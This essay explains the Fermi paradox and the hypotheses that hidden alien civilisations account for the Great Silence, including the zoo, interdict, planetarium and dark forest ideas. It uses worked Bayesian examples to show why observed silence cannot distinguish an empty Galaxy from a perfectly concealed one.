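# Hidden civilisations and the Fermi paradox: why silence cannot tell the hypotheses apart

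## The Fermi question and the evidence it rests on

The Fermi paradox is the conflict between the expectation that technological civilisations are common and the lack of any evidence for them. Our Galaxy, the Milky Way, holds more than a hundred billion stars, and planets are common around them. Life appeared early in Earth's history, which suggests that it starts easily, and most Earth-like planets have had longer than Earth to produce it. Some writers conclude from the lack of evidence that no other civilisations exist. Others think the searches have hardly begun, and a few think that civilisations fill the Galaxy and deliberately hide from us. A Galaxy of well-hidden civilisations would look the same from Earth as an empty one.

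### From a lunch to an argument

The Fermi question takes its name from a lunch in the summer of 1950 at Los Alamos, the American nuclear weapons laboratory, where the physicist Enrico Fermi ate with three colleagues, Emil Konopinski, Edward Teller and Herbert York. On the walk over, they had talked about flying saucers and a *New Yorker* cartoon in which little green men stole New York's trash cans. At the table, Fermi suddenly asked where everybody was. The others laughed because they understood that he meant extraterrestrials. *Where Is Everybody?* (Jones, 1985) contains letters from the three colleagues, each of whom remembered the question in slightly different words. Only York recalled that Fermi then estimated the probability of Earth-like planets, of life on them, and of something like humans given life, along with the likely duration of high technology, and concluded that we ought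 to have had visitors long ago and many times over.

*An Explanation for the Absence of Extraterrestrials on Earth* (Hart, 1975) turned Fermi's question into an argument. It starts from the observation that there are no intelligent beings from outer space on Earth now, which Hart labelled "Fact A". Hart reasoned that if such beings existed elsewhere in the Galaxy, they would eventually have achieved space travel and colonised it. He concluded that "they are not here; therefore they do not exist."

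Hart knew that Fact A might have other explanations, so he sorted them into four classes and attacked each in turn.

- Physical explanations make interstellar travel infeasible. Hart calculated that a fusion-powered ship travelling at a tenth of the speed of light would have to set out with about nine times its own weight in fuel, which he thought modest.
- Sociological explanations have the extraterrestrials staying away by choice or destroying themselves. Hart included here the zoo hypothesis, on which others have set Earth aside as a kind of wildlife preserve. His reply was that any such explanation must hold for every civilisation at every stage of its history. A contemplative people may turn to exploration a thousand years later, and their neighbours may never have been contemplative at all.
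- Temporal explanations give the travellers too little time to have reached us, which Hart thought would take a remarkable coincidence.
- The remaining explanations allow past visits. They leave unexplained why none of the visitors stayed.

He concluded that we are probably the first civilisation in the Galaxy and that an extensive search for radio messages would probably waste time and money.

David Viewing published similar reasoning in the same year as Hart but reached a different conclusion. Crawford (2026), in *Some Thoughts on the Future of Technosignature Searches*, credits Viewing with first making the paradox explicit: all our logic assures us that we are not unique, "And yet we do not see them." Viewing's two possible explanations were that intelligent life is much rarer than people commonly believe, or that someone has kept our region of space in a natural state. He wanted to look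 for both signals and probes, whereas Hart wanted to give up listening.

Gray (2016), in *The Fermi Paradox is Neither Fermi's Nor a Paradox*, criticised the label. He traced the phrase to a 1977 paper, where it already appeared alongside Hart's conclusion, and argued that Fermi had doubted interstellar travel but never the existence of extraterrestrials. However, this argument relies on York's memory of the reasons Fermi offered for the lack of visitors (travel is impossible, or not worth the effort, or civilisations die too soon). York told Jones that he was hazy about exactly those remarks and that they should probably be discounted. Gray's excerpt also leaves out the preceding calculation, which is rather close to the later argument.

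Gray's logical objection is stronger. A paradox needs premises we have good reason to accept, and Hart's are guesses: that interstellar travel is feasible, that the Galaxy would fill quickly, that Earth would be among the colonised worlds, and that the colonised state would last for millions or billions of years. If any of them is false, there is no contradiction to explain. Ćirković (2016), in *Fermi's Paradox Is a Daunting Problem*, answered that a name is not evidence (planetary nebulae have nothing to do with planets) and that the problem is wider than visits to Earth. This wider problem, called the Great Silence, is that we detect no trace of any kind, when many civilisations with the capacities we usually assume ought to have left some. It remains a problem even if nobody ever travels between the stars, but it is not a logical contradiction, since our assumptions about those capacities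 may be wrong.

### The timescales

Put in steps, the argument runs like this:

1. Many planets like Earth are much older than Earth.
2. If life and technology arise on a fair share of them, and take about as long as they did here, many civilisations had a long head start on ours.
3. A civilisation that sends ships or probes to nearby stars, from which others go on to the next stars, can cross the Galaxy in a time that is short compared with that head start.
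4. So somebody should have reached us by now, or done something large enough for us to see.
5. We find nothing of the kind.

The third step is mostly arithmetic. The Galaxy is about 100,000 light-years across, so a traveller at a tenth of the speed of light needs a million years to cross it. Hart estimated that a colonising frontier would spread through most of the Galaxy in 650,000 years, or about double that if each colony waited as long as a voyage lasts before sending out its own ships. Ćirković (2009), in *Fermi's Paradox*, gives a range of one million to a hundred million years because we don't know how anyone would travel. Even the upper figure is small beside Earth's age of 4.5 billion years. Vidal, Fields and colleagues (2026) calculate in *The Search for Technosignatures* that a civilisation moving continuously at a tenth of light speed could have crossed the Galaxy 4,500 times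 since Earth formed.

William Newman and Carl Sagan disputed the short timescale in 1981. They argued that a long-lived civilisation must keep its population growth low, and that its frontier might then take as long as the Galaxy has existed, or longer, to cross it. Carroll-Nellenback, Frank and colleagues (2019), in *The Fermi Paradox and the Aurora Effect*, object to solutions that need every settlement to lose interest in its neighbours permanently. They modelled a frontier with limited ship speeds and ranges, included the drift of stars, which carries settlements along, and found that the Galaxy still fills readily within its age.

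But the same model weakens Hart's conclusion. If settlements can die out and good planets are scarce, the Galaxy reaches a steady state in which some regions are inhabited while others stay empty for very long periods. Earth could be in one of the empty regions, so Fact A does not imply that the Galaxy is empty, even if civilisations can cross it quickly.

Astronomers have estimates of planetary ages for the first step. In *An Estimate of the Age Distribution of Terrestrial Planets in the Universe*, Lineweaver (2001) combined the history of star formation with the supply of elements heavier than helium. Rocky planets need these elements, which stars produce gradually, but stars very rich in them tend to have close-in giant planets that would have destroyed any small planets while migrating inward. Lineweaver estimated that three quarters of Earth-like planets are older than Earth, and that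 the average one is 1.8 ± 0.9 billion years older. Zackrisson, Calissendorff and colleagues (2016) used simulated galaxies in *Terrestrial planets across space and time* and found a larger average gap of 2.8 billion years for rocky planets around Sun-like stars. Both estimates cover planets across the Universe but don't indicate which of them have life.

If the gap is roughly two billion years, it is between twenty and two thousand times the crossing time, so it is very hard to believe that other civilisations have not had time to reach us yet. Hart had made the same point by dividing the age of the Galaxy, about ten billion years, into units of two million years. For us to have arisen just before the first travellers could reach us, the Galaxy must have gone some 5,000 units without producing a star-faring species and then produced two within a single unit.

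The second step has no comparable evidence to support it. We know of one planet where life began and one species that built radio telescopes. We can use the ages of planets to estimate how much time was available for life and technology to develop, but not how often they did.

### How many now, and how many ever

The usual way of laying out that ignorance is the equation that the astronomer Frank Drake wrote for a meeting in 1961:

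$$N = R_* \times f_p \times n_e \times f_l \times f_i \times f_c \times L$$

Here N is the number of civilisations in the Galaxy that we could detect now. R* is the number of stars formed per year, f_p the fraction of stars with planets, and n_e the number of suitable planets in each such system. The next three terms are the fraction of those planets where life starts, the fraction of planets with life where intelligence evolves, and the fraction of intelligent species that become detectable. L is the number of years a civilisation stays detectable.

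In Crawford's most optimistic case, each of the first six terms of the Drake equation equals one, so one civilisation arises every year. If each lasts 1,000 years, about 1,000 exist today, or one for every hundred million stars. The nearest would probably be several thousand light-years away, plausibly out of reach of our searches so far. Even under these very generous assumptions, then, it is not very surprising that we have detected no one.

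The first six terms multiplied together give a rate of one new civilisation per year. The Galaxy has been forming stars for about ten billion years, so about ten billion civilisations would have existed in total, and roughly a tenth of all stars would have hosted one at some time. About 4.5 billion of the civilisations would have arisen since Earth formed. If only one in a million of these ever took to interstellar travel, that would still leave 4,500 travelling civilisations.

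The ratio between the two totals does not depend on optimistic assumptions about how often civilisations arise. If they arose a million times less often, the expected number alive at any moment would be a thousandth, effectively none, but 10,000 would still have come and gone. A radio telescope can only detect civilisations whose signals are arriving now, whereas lasting traces, such as an abandoned probe or an altered planet, could come from any of the 10,000. This is why Crawford thinks Earth's undisturbed history is stronger evidence for the paradox than the silence of the radio sky.

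### What we have actually observed

A technosignature is any observable effect of technology, such as a radio signal, waste heat or an artefact. The astronomer Jill Tarter coined the term in 2007. A search that finds no technosignatures has a null result. *A Less Terrifying Universe?* (Corbet, 2025) lists the evidence that one might expect from civilisations spread across the Galaxy: artificial beacons, waste heat from enormous structures built around stars to collect their energy, artefacts in the Solar System, and extraterrestrials on Earth. Nobody has definitely detected any of these. Crawford adds that no other civilisation has ever taken over Earth for its own purposes, since otherwise we would not be here with our evolutionary history intact.

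These items differ in quality. The first three are null results from searches that have covered only a small part of the search space. They also show only that no technosignature has been *recognised*. Astronomers treat a source as natural unless it is clearly artificial, so an artificial source could in principle already be catalogued as natural. Crawford takes this possibility seriously but doubts that it explains the paradox, because many activities would be unmistakable.

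The absence of a takeover is far more secure, because establishing it requires no telescope. It rules out a lasting occupation that displaced life on Earth, but not a short stay in the distant past, because erosion and the movement of the crust destroy the traces. Vidal and colleagues cite an estimate that artefacts of a population older than about four million years would be unlikely to turn up.

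Three different states of the Galaxy fit these observations. Civilisations may be so rare that no others have arisen within reach of us, or at all. Others may exist that we have not yet found, though they have made no effort to avoid us. As *Undetected past contacts with technological species* (2026) points out, a signal has to be passing Earth during the years when we are listening, and even then it may be too weak or too much like background noise to notice. Corbet's own proposal is of this kind, with a modest number of civilisations whose technology is not very far beyond ours, none of which builds long-lived beacons or fills the Galaxy with probes. Or other civilisations may be hidden, which means that somebody has acted to keep us from detecting them. Proposals of this last kind are concealment hypotheses.

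Hart concluded that extraterrestrials are not there because they have not been found. Vidal and colleagues call this inference flawed, because hardly anyone has searched systematically for probes or for traces of visits. Their objection is fair for probes, but it is less persuasive against the evidence that no takeover has happened, which further searching is unlikely to overturn.

### Weighing explanations against evidence

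When several explanations fit the same evidence, we can compare them by how well each one fits and how believable it was to begin with. Probability theory treats these separately. The prior probability of a hypothesis is its probability before a given piece of evidence comes in, and the posterior probability is its probability afterwards. The likelihood is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. It is easy to confuse with the posterior, but even if an empty Galaxy would certainly be silent, observing silence does not make it certain that the Galaxy is empty.

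Bayes' rule connects them. For two hypotheses A and B and a piece of evidence E, its odds form is

$$\frac{P(A \mid E)}{P(B \mid E)} = \frac{P(A)}{P(B)} \times \frac{P(E \mid A)}{P(E \mid B)}$$

where P(A | E) means the probability of A given E. In words, the posterior odds equal the prior odds multiplied by the ratio of the likelihoods. That ratio is the Bayes factor. Above 1 it favours A, below 1 it favours B, and at exactly 1 the evidence leaves the odds where they were.

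Suppose you ring a neighbour's doorbell and think she is equally likely to be in or out, so your prior odds are 1 to 1. When she is in, she answers four times out of five. This time nobody answers. The probability of that is 0.2 if she is in and 1 if she is out, so the Bayes factor is 0.2 and the odds that she is in fall to 1 to 5, or about 17 per cent. A friend who saw her car outside might have started at 9 to 1 in favour of her being in. After the same unanswered ring, the friend's odds would be 9 to 5, or about 64 per cent. You should both cut your odds by a factor of five, but you will still disagree about whether she is at home.

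## Proposals that civilisations exist but stay hidden

Concealment hypotheses all propose that civilisations exist but hide, and they differ on who is hiding, from whom, how and why. A civilisation might hide because it is frightened, or because it is curious about what we do when nobody answers. We would observe the same silence in both cases, so we could not tell which motive was behind it.

The proposals also differ in how well the hiding works. Total concealment would defeat every observation we could ever make, whereas a search has some chance of success if the concealment is leaky. Authors often don't state which kind they mean, although the choice makes a large difference to whether anyone could ever test the idea.

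### The zoo and the laboratory

The radio astronomer John Ball made the best-known proposal in *The Zoo Hypothesis* (1973). He suggested that intelligent life may be almost everywhere, and that it has set us aside in a wilderness area or zoo. He kept the usual assumptions that life emerges wherever conditions allow and that many places have such conditions but, according to Universe Today, rejected the assumption that "they" want to talk to us.

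Webb (2015), in *If the Universe Is Teeming with Aliens... Where Is Everybody?*, sets out the rest of Ball's reasoning, an analogy with human history. Many technological civilisations stagnate or face destruction, but some keep developing. The most advanced destroy, tame or absorb the others and end up in control, so only their wishes matter to us. Humans with power over nature sometimes set aside land where other species can develop naturally, and Ball supposed that advanced civilisations would do the same with planets.

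Ball predicted that we shall never find the zookeepers because "they do not want to be found" and have the technology to make sure of it (quoted in Nielsen 2015, *The Zoo Hypothesis as Thought Experiment*).

Ball later gave a fuller motive, taken from a 1977 paper by Thomas Kuiper and Mark Morris. If a superior civilisation gave us everything it knew, we would have nothing left to discover and our development would stop. Ball said he would rather do research than be a perpetual pupil, so he thought isolation was probably good for both sides. The astronomer David Brin collected other possible motives in 1983, some of which appear in Centauri Dreams' *Can the 'Zoo Hypothesis' Be Saved?* (2024). The hidden civilisations may be waiting until we are mature enough to join a galactic club, or may have quarantined us because we are dangerous.

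IFLScience's *The Laboratory Hypothesis* reports that the 1973 paper also contains a variant, which Ball called "morbid and grotesque", in which we are the subjects of an experiment. Ball's zookeepers leave the animals alone, so visible interference would count against the zoo hypothesis. Experimenters can interfere whenever they like, and might even plant evidence, so it is hard to name any observation that the laboratory hypothesis rules out.

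Webb points to two gaps in the zoo hypothesis. It might explain why ethical visitors would leave a planet with intelligent life alone, but for most of its history Earth had only single-celled organisms, and nobody colonised it then either. Second, a policy of keeping away from Earth does not by itself explain the silence from every star we have examined, since it is not obvious why civilisations thousands of light-years away would give up their engineering projects and radio traffic on our account.

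### Ball's ten categories

Ball (1985), in *Extraterrestrial Intelligence*, arranged the possible answers to Fermi's question in ten categories:

1. There are no other civilisations, or none as developed as ours.
2. Others exist but are very primitive and don't know we are here.
3. Others are at about our level, suspect that we might be here, and might like to talk.
4. Others know we are here and would like to talk, if only they could attract our attention.
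5. Others know we are here and don't care.
6. A few of their scientists are studying us discreetly.
7. They are studying us in some detail, but inconspicuously.
8. They are studying us and occasionally dabbling in our affairs.
9. We are an experiment in their laboratory.
10. A supernatural god exists.

The zoo hypothesis covers categories 6 and 7. Ball wrote that his colleagues in radio astronomy mostly favoured categories 2 to 4, and he thought they vastly underestimated the extraterrestrials. He argued that we will catalogue the Galaxy's living planets as soon as we can, so a more advanced civilisation has presumably already done so and knows about Earth. If it had wanted to announce itself, we would have noticed. Ball considered category 5 likely, but unpopular because people like to feel important. He thought the most likely answer was some mixture of categories, with one civilisation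 studying us, for example, while another is still primitive.

Ball placed the limit of science between categories 7 and 8. He argued that if advanced civilisations are dabbling in our affairs, our experiments and observations become suspect, along with everything we have concluded from them. He added that calling a hypothesis unscientific is very different from calling it wrong.

In 1985, Ball accepted as scientific a hypothesis in which civilisations hide, but not one in which they tamper with evidence. His own zoo hypothesis of 1973 may require tampering. If a distant civilisation outside the zookeepers' control sent a strong radio signal while one of our telescopes was pointing the right way, the zookeepers could guarantee that we never found anyone only by blocking the signal or corrupting the recording. We could then no longer trust our observations. If the zookeepers only stayed quiet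 and kept their distance, our science would be intact, so Ball could defend that version of the hypothesis, but it allows for us to discover another civilisation.

### The interdict and the leaky embargo

In 1987 Martyn Fogg, a British writer on planetary engineering, proposed the interdict hypothesis, an enlarged version of the zoo hypothesis that Webb describes in detail. Fogg modelled how early civilisations would arise, expand and meet. With plausible-looking parameters, civilisations always filled his model Galaxy before the Solar System formed, sometimes as a few large empires and sometimes as many small ones.

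Fogg then supposed that the urge to expand dies away once nearly every star has inhabitants. Civilisations would settle their problems of aggression and population growth, mix, and begin an age of communication in which knowledge is the most valuable resource. A planet with its own life would then be worth more undisturbed than settled, because its life generates irreplaceable information. Civilisations would lose little by leaving such planets alone. Fogg estimated that only 0.6 per cent of stars have one, and people living in large space habitats could do without planets altogether.

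So the members of this "Galactic Club" agree not to interfere with any living planet. Earth came under the agreement billions of years ago, when a visitor found primitive organisms here. This fills one gap in Ball's account, because protection no longer has to wait for intelligent life. But Fogg makes the other gap worse, because almost every star system in his Galaxy is inhabited, and that much activity would be very hard to hide. The wish to preserve Earth as a source of information explains why the civilisations would stay out of the Solar System, but not why they would be invisible from it. Webb also doubts that cultures could keep to common rules in a Galaxy where a message takes up to 100,000 years to arrive.

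The atmospheric scientist James Deardorff proposed the opposite adjustment, known as the leaky embargo, in which the hiding is deliberately incomplete. In his proposal, advanced and benevolent extraterrestrials have placed an embargo on official contact with humanity, but they do contact individuals whose stories scientists and governments are unlikely to believe. Their aim is to prepare us gradually for the shock of an open meeting. Under this proposal, some sightings of flying saucers could be of real alien spacecraft. Believers in flying saucers also tend to like the zoo hypothesis, but Webb points out that this is a mistake, because under Ball's version we should not see any.

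In Deardorff's leaky embargo hypothesis, extraterrestrials deliberately reveal themselves only in ways that scientists will dismiss, so a serious search is no more likely to succeed than it would be under total concealment. The hypothesis predicts strange stories from unreliable witnesses, which we do observe. However, we would expect such stories even if we were alone in the Galaxy, because people misidentify lights in the sky and invent encounters.

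### The planetarium

A civilisation could also hide by controlling what we see. The science fiction author Stephen Baxter (2001) suggested in *The Planetarium Hypothesis* that we may be living in an artificial universe, perhaps a virtual reality, that makes the real one look empty. The illusion might cover everything we experience or only the stars, leaving Earth real. Universe Today's *Beyond Fermi's Paradox VII* suggests that the builders may want to stop us from spreading, or to protect us, themselves or other species from the dangers of contact, which among human cultures has often ended in conquest.

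Baxter's contribution was to ask how large such an illusion could be. He considered a perfect simulation, one that no conceivable test could tell apart from the real thing. Physics sets a maximum, the Bekenstein bound, on how much information a region can contain. Webb gives it roughly as

$$I_{\max} \approx 2.5 \times 10^{43} \times M \times R$$

where I is in bits, M is the mass in the region in kilograms and R is its radius in metres. A single hydrogen atom could in theory hold about a million bits. At a constant density, mass grows with the cube of the radius, so the maximum information grows with its fourth power: double the radius and the builder may have sixteen times as much to simulate. Thermodynamics then gives the energy required.

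Baxter compared these requirements with the energy available to civilisations on the Kardashev scale, which the Soviet astrophysicist Nikolai Kardashev introduced in 1964. A Type I civilisation can use the energy of a planet, a Type II civilisation that of a star (about 4 × 10²⁶ watts), and a Type III civilisation that of a galaxy (about 4 × 10³⁷ watts). This comparison gives the following limits on a perfect illusion.

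- A Type I civilisation could simulate about 10,000 square kilometres of Earth's surface, a square 100 kilometres on a side, up to a height of about one kilometre. Webb notes that this would not have covered ancient Sumer.
- A Type II civilisation could have deceived Columbus, but Captain Cook's voyages might have exposed it.
- A Type III civilisation could manage a sphere with a radius of about 100 astronomical units (AU), or 100 times the distance from Earth to the Sun.
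- No conceivable generator could contain a human culture spanning about 100 light-years.

A perfect planetarium can therefore fool us only until we explore far enough. If its builders have one galaxy's energy, the illusion should fail when we explore beyond about 100 AU. The Voyager 1 probe was already 127 AU away when Webb wrote, and it had found no sign of an illusion. Webb concluded that we don't live in a perfect simulation.

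This argument does not rule out a planetarium. Baxter's final limit of 100 light-years is more than six million AU, so a builder with the energy of many galaxies could still simulate space far beyond Voyager 1. Even a Type III builder might manage with a simpler method. We receive only a faint radio signal from Voyager 1, and faking that is far easier than simulating every atom of the space around the probe. Webb accepts that the builders might have simplified the simulation to extend the boundary, but he replies that the illusion would then be imperfect, so our instruments could in principle detect the inconsistencies. Nobody knows which instruments would do so or when. The calculation also assumes that the builders obey the laws of physics that we have measured from inside the planetarium.

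Voyager 1 has therefore excluded only a narrow version of Baxter's idea, in which a single galaxy's worth of energy supports a simulation that is flawless everywhere our probes have been. Excluding every perfect version would take much longer, because a ship travelling at a tenth of the speed of light needs a thousand years to cross 100 light-years. According to Webb, Baxter proposed the idea only as a possibility to eliminate.

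Ball and Webb rank the zoo and planetarium hypotheses in opposite orders. The planetarium hypothesis is outside science by Ball's criterion, because the planetarium's builders would corrupt our observations. Webb prefers it to the zoo hypothesis because it makes testable predictions.

### The dark forest

All of these proposals give Earth special treatment, as a reserve, an experiment or an audience. Under the dark forest hypothesis, by contrast, every civilisation hides from all the others out of fear, and none gives Earth any particular attention.

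The name comes from the Chinese novelist Liu Cixin's *The Dark Forest* (2008), though the idea is older. In Greg Bear's novel *The Forge of God* (1987), a character compares humanity to a lost infant crying in the woods and attracting wolves. Liu's characters give an argument for it:

1. Survival is the primary need of every civilisation.
2. Civilisations keep expanding, but the amount of matter in the universe stays the same, so they are potential competitors.
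3. Two civilisations that discover each other cannot be sure of each other's intentions. Neither can be sure what the other believes about its own intentions either, so even two peaceful civilisations have reason to worry. Liu calls this the chain of suspicion.
4. A weaker civilisation may suddenly overtake a stronger one through a "technological explosion", so it is dangerous to wait and see.
5. The safest policy is to destroy any civilisation you discover, and to avoid discovery yourself.

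Unlike Fogg's interdict, this arrangement needs no treaty. Each civilisation keeps quiet for its own sake, and any that fail to do so soon disappear. But the fifth step follows only if an attack takes few resources, works reliably and is hard to trace. If the victim has colonies that survive, or if a third party sees the attack, striking first may be riskier than not attacking.

Civilisations may also be unable to hide. Ball wrote that the Sun, Earth and mankind are all conspicuous and that "there's no way to hide". Earth had life for billions of years before anyone here could conceal it, and nobody has destroyed it. The hunters must therefore be ignoring planets without technology, or be too few or too far away to have noticed this one. Either way, concealment is imperfect. A young civilisation will probably broadcast before it learns to be afraid, as humans did, and another civilisation's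 telescope could detect it before the hunters arrive. The hunters' weapons might be visible too, especially if they are self-reproducing machines that travel from star to star, which Brin discussed in 1983 as "deadly probes".

### What each proposal forbids

| Proposal | Who hides from whom | Motive | Means | What we should not observe | Total or leaky |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zoo (Ball) | Advanced civilisations from us | To let us develop undisturbed | Avoiding us and suppressing any traces | Any signal, visitor or artefact | Total in 1973; leaky if the keepers only stay quiet |
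| Laboratory (Ball) | Experimenters from their subjects | To study us by experiment | Control over our surroundings | Nothing definite, since they could show us anything | Total if they wish |
| Interdict (Fogg) | A settled Galaxy from all living planets | To preserve sources of information | A common agreement to keep out | Colonies or open visits in the Solar System | Leaky, unless they also hide everything elsewhere |
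| Leaky embargo (Deardorff) | Benevolent visitors from scientists and governments | To prepare us slowly | Contact only with people whom few will believe | Evidence good enough to convince scientists | Leaky to individuals, total to science |
| Planetarium (Baxter) | The builders from those inside | Perhaps protection or containment | An artificial universe | Other civilisations, or a flaw in the illusion | Total up to a maximum size, if perfect |
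| Dark forest (Liu) | Every civilisation from every other | Fear of attack | Silence, and destruction of the careless | Long-lived beacons or other conspicuous activity | Leaky |

The proposed motives for hiding range from kindness to terror, but observations give astronomers very little help in working out which is right. The laboratory hypothesis is compatible with any observation. Under all the other proposals, we should expect no technosignature that scientists would accept, or at most a rare and accidental one. We would also expect to find none if the Galaxy were empty.

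Unlike silence, a discovery would help us tell these hypotheses apart. If someone found an ancient alien probe in the asteroid belt, Ball's original zoo hypothesis would be wrong, because the keepers would have failed to hide. The interdict hypothesis would easily fit the find, since we might expect a Galactic Club that studies living planets to leave monitoring devices. The dark forest would be harder to defend, because we would have to explain why the probe's owners had found Earth and left it alone. A long-lived beacon would also be hard to reconcile with the dark forest, because its operators would have advertised their position and survived.

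### "The zoo hypothesis or nothing"

Crawford and Schulze-Makuch (2024), in *Is the apparent absence of extraterrestrial technological civilizations down to the zoo...*, reviewed the proposed solutions to the Fermi paradox and concluded that only two remain. Either technological civilisations are extremely rare or absent in the Galaxy, or they exist and are deliberately hiding from us.

They doubt the second option. Centauri Dreams quotes their objection that independently evolved civilisations would all have to keep the same rules, perhaps for billions of years, while hiding a great many inhabited planets, the waste heat of their technology and the debris of their space travel. They consider two possible answers. One is that the first civilisation in the Galaxy might impose its rules on all later ones. Duncan Forgan's *Spatio-Temporal Constraints on the Zoo Hypothesis* (2011) traces this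 idea to Ronald Bracewell and says T. W. Hair developed it further. The other is that the hiding might be recent. The physicist Amri Wandel has suggested that extraterrestrials who care only about technological societies would need to stay hidden for a few thousand years at most, and perhaps only a few hundred.

Despite all this, Crawford and Schulze-Makuch keep the zoo hypothesis because they think the other explanations are worse. Crawford's optimistic estimate of 4,500 travelling civilisations since Earth formed helps to explain why. An explanation such as self-destruction or lack of interest has to apply to every one of them, the test Hart set in 1975. If it fails for even a few, their absence still needs explaining.

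They also argue that a strong commitment to exploring the Universe may let us decide between the two options within half a century. This can only be true if the concealment is imperfect, because no amount of exploration could distinguish an empty Galaxy from one whose civilisations were perfectly hidden. The zoo hypothesis they hope to test therefore differs slightly from the one Ball described in 1973.

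The dichotomy leaves out civilisations that exist and aren't hiding but that we haven't found. Ball's category 5, in which others know about us and don't care, is one example. Carl Sagan's *On the Detectivity of Advanced Galactic Civilizations* (1973), published in the same issue of *Icarus* as the zoo hypothesis, gives another. Sagan supposed that societies past a certain point in their development use better communication technology, which we can't detect, and so go unnoticed without trying to hide. If that point lies about a thousand years in our future, only about one in 10,000 of the Galaxy's technical civilisations is accessible to us, and the nearest of those is about 10,000 light-years away.

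Sagan's argument addresses the radio silence but not the lack of visitors. To explain the lack of visitors, the unfound option needs civilisations that seldom travel, or that travel without filling the Galaxy. Drake argued that colonising other stars takes at least ten million times as much energy as colonising closer to home, so it would not solve the problem of a growing population. This is a better kind of explanation than a change of mood, since the energy requirements apply to every civilisation. But population growth is only one reason to travel, and a small robotic probe needs far less energy than a ship full of colonists. Turner (1985), in *Galactic Colonization and Competition in a Young Galactic Disk*, argued that colonisation would probably not fill the Galaxy even if long-lived civilisations arose very often and commonly colonised other stars. Carroll-Nellenback and his colleagues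 later reached a similar result with their model.

A rough calculation shows that Earth could have had no visitors even if the Galaxy contains many civilisations and none of them is hiding. Suppose that one civilisation arises every thousand years and lasts for a million years. About 1,000 then exist at any time, and about 4.5 million have arisen since Earth formed. If one in ten million travels between the stars, the expected number of travelling civilisations over that whole period is 0.45, and the chance that there have been none is about 64 per cent.

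Crawford and Schulze-Makuch could reply that a thousand civilisations among more than a hundred billion stars is what they mean by "extremely rare". The disagreement would then be partly about words, although a Galaxy with a thousand civilisations is very different from one with only ours. They could also object that one in ten million is a suspiciously small fraction, since a civilisation that lasts a million years has many opportunities to change its mind about travel. This objection is fair, and much the same as the one they make to the zoo hypothesis. But the unfound option does not depend on such a small fraction. Travellers may have settled other regions and never come here, or sent small probes that we have not found. Webb thinks we cannot rule out such probes even in our own Solar System, because our chance of coming across one by accident is essentially zero.

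## How silence changes the odds between the hypotheses

If the neighbour who didn't answer her doorbell might have been at home avoiding you, you can't tell from the unanswered ring whether she was avoiding you or out. The unanswered ring does count against her being at home and willing to talk. Likewise, the Galaxy's silence has a Bayes factor of exactly 1 between an empty Galaxy and a perfectly hidden civilisation, because both make silence certain. It does count against hypotheses under which we might have heard something.

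### Four hypotheses and one observation

Suppose only four states of the Galaxy are possible. It may be empty apart from us, or it may contain civilisations that make no effort to hide, which the table below calls "visible". It may instead contain zookeepers who hide from us, or civilisations that hide from one another out of fear, as in the dark forest hypothesis. The priors are only illustrative, and whether anyone could justify better ones is a separate problem.

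Suppose also that if visible civilisations exist, our searches had a 90% chance of finding them, so the probability of silence is 0.10. For now, we assume that both kinds of concealment are total, although hunters in a dark forest would probably give themselves away occasionally.

| Hypothesis | Prior | Probability of silence | Prior × probability of silence | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty Galaxy | 0.30 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.545 |
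| Visible civilisations | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.091 |
| Zoo | 0.15 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.273 |
| Hiding from fear | 0.05 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.091 |
| Total | 1 | | 0.55 | 1 |

The products in the fourth column add up to 0.55, which is the overall probability of silence. Dividing each product by 0.55 gives the posterior probabilities.

Silence is evidence against other civilisations, lowering the probability that any exist from 0.70 to about 0.45. But only visible civilisations become less probable, falling from 0.50 to 0.09. The probabilities of the other three hypotheses all rise by the same factor, 1/0.55 or about 1.8, so the odds between them don't change. An empty Galaxy is still twice as probable as the zoo, and the zoo is still three times as probable as hiding from fear.

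Silence raises the probability of the zoo hypothesis from 0.15 to 0.27 and that of an empty Galaxy from 0.30 to 0.545. Both rise because silence makes visible civilisations less probable, and the probabilities must still add up to 1. Silence is therefore evidence for both hypotheses against visible civilisations, but it doesn't favour either one over the other.

The figure of 0.10 rests on a generous view of our searches. Crawford points out that a lack of evidence counts as evidence of absence only if we have searched the relevant possibilities well enough, and thinks that in many respects we are far from having done so. If our searches had covered so little that the probability of silence given visible civilisations were 0.90, the probability that anyone exists would fall only from 0.70 to 0.68. People who disagree about how much of the sky we have searched should therefore disagree about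 whether visible civilisations exist, but the odds between the zoo and the empty Galaxy are 2 to 1 on either figure.

Other observations can leave the same ambiguity. Crawford imagines that astronomers find many planets with rich biospheres but no trace of technology. This might mean that civilisations are hiding, since life had so many chances to produce them. It could equally mean that the step from complex life to technology is extremely hard, and that there are no civilisations to hide. The discovery would count heavily against the idea that life is rare, but we still could not tell whether civilisations were hidden or absent.

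### When absence of evidence is evidence of absence

There is a well-known maxim that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence. As a general rule it is wrong, and the example shows why. A probability that we hold before looking has to equal the average of the probabilities we would hold after each possible result, weighted by how likely each result is. In the example, the chance of detecting somebody was 0.45, and a detection would have raised the probability that others exist to 1. The chance of silence was 0.55, and silence lowers it to 0.4545. The average is

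$$0.45 \times 1 + 0.55 \times 0.4545 = 0.70$$

which is the prior. If one possible result would push the probability above 0.70, the other has to push it below, or the average could not come out right. So if finding something would raise the probability of a hypothesis, not finding it must lower that probability. An essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky on the website Read the Sequences derives the rule in this way, and adds that an absence may be strong evidence or very weak evidence, depending on how likely the cause was to produce a sign.

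The rule also explains why the probability of the zoo hypothesis rose. Detecting another civilisation would have refuted total concealment and cut that probability from 0.15 to zero, so failing to detect one had to raise it.

This settles the direction of the change but not its size. The philosopher Elliott Sober uses the law of likelihood, under which the Bayes factor gives both the direction and the strength of the evidence. In his main example, he asks whether failing to find a fossil intermediate between two living species is evidence that they don't share an ancestor, if finding one would be evidence that they do.

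Most dead animals never become fossils, and most fossils stay in the ground, so an intermediate fossil is unlikely to be found even if the species share an ancestor. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of finding one is 1 in 100 if they share an ancestor and 1 in 10,000 if they don't. Finding one would favour shared ancestry by a factor of 100. Not finding one has a probability of 0.99 under shared ancestry and 0.9999 under separate ancestry, so it favours separate ancestry by a factor of only about 1.01. This is evidence against shared ancestry, as the rule requires, but it is too weak to justify a change of mind.

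A single clear radio message would settle whether anyone else exists, but a brief search that finds nothing hardly changes the odds. The maxim that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence is a fair warning against reading too much into such a search. It is strictly true only when the evidence is equally probable whether or not the thing in question exists. Silence is equally probable if the Galaxy is empty or if every civilisation in it is completely hidden, so it doesn't change the odds between those two hypotheses.

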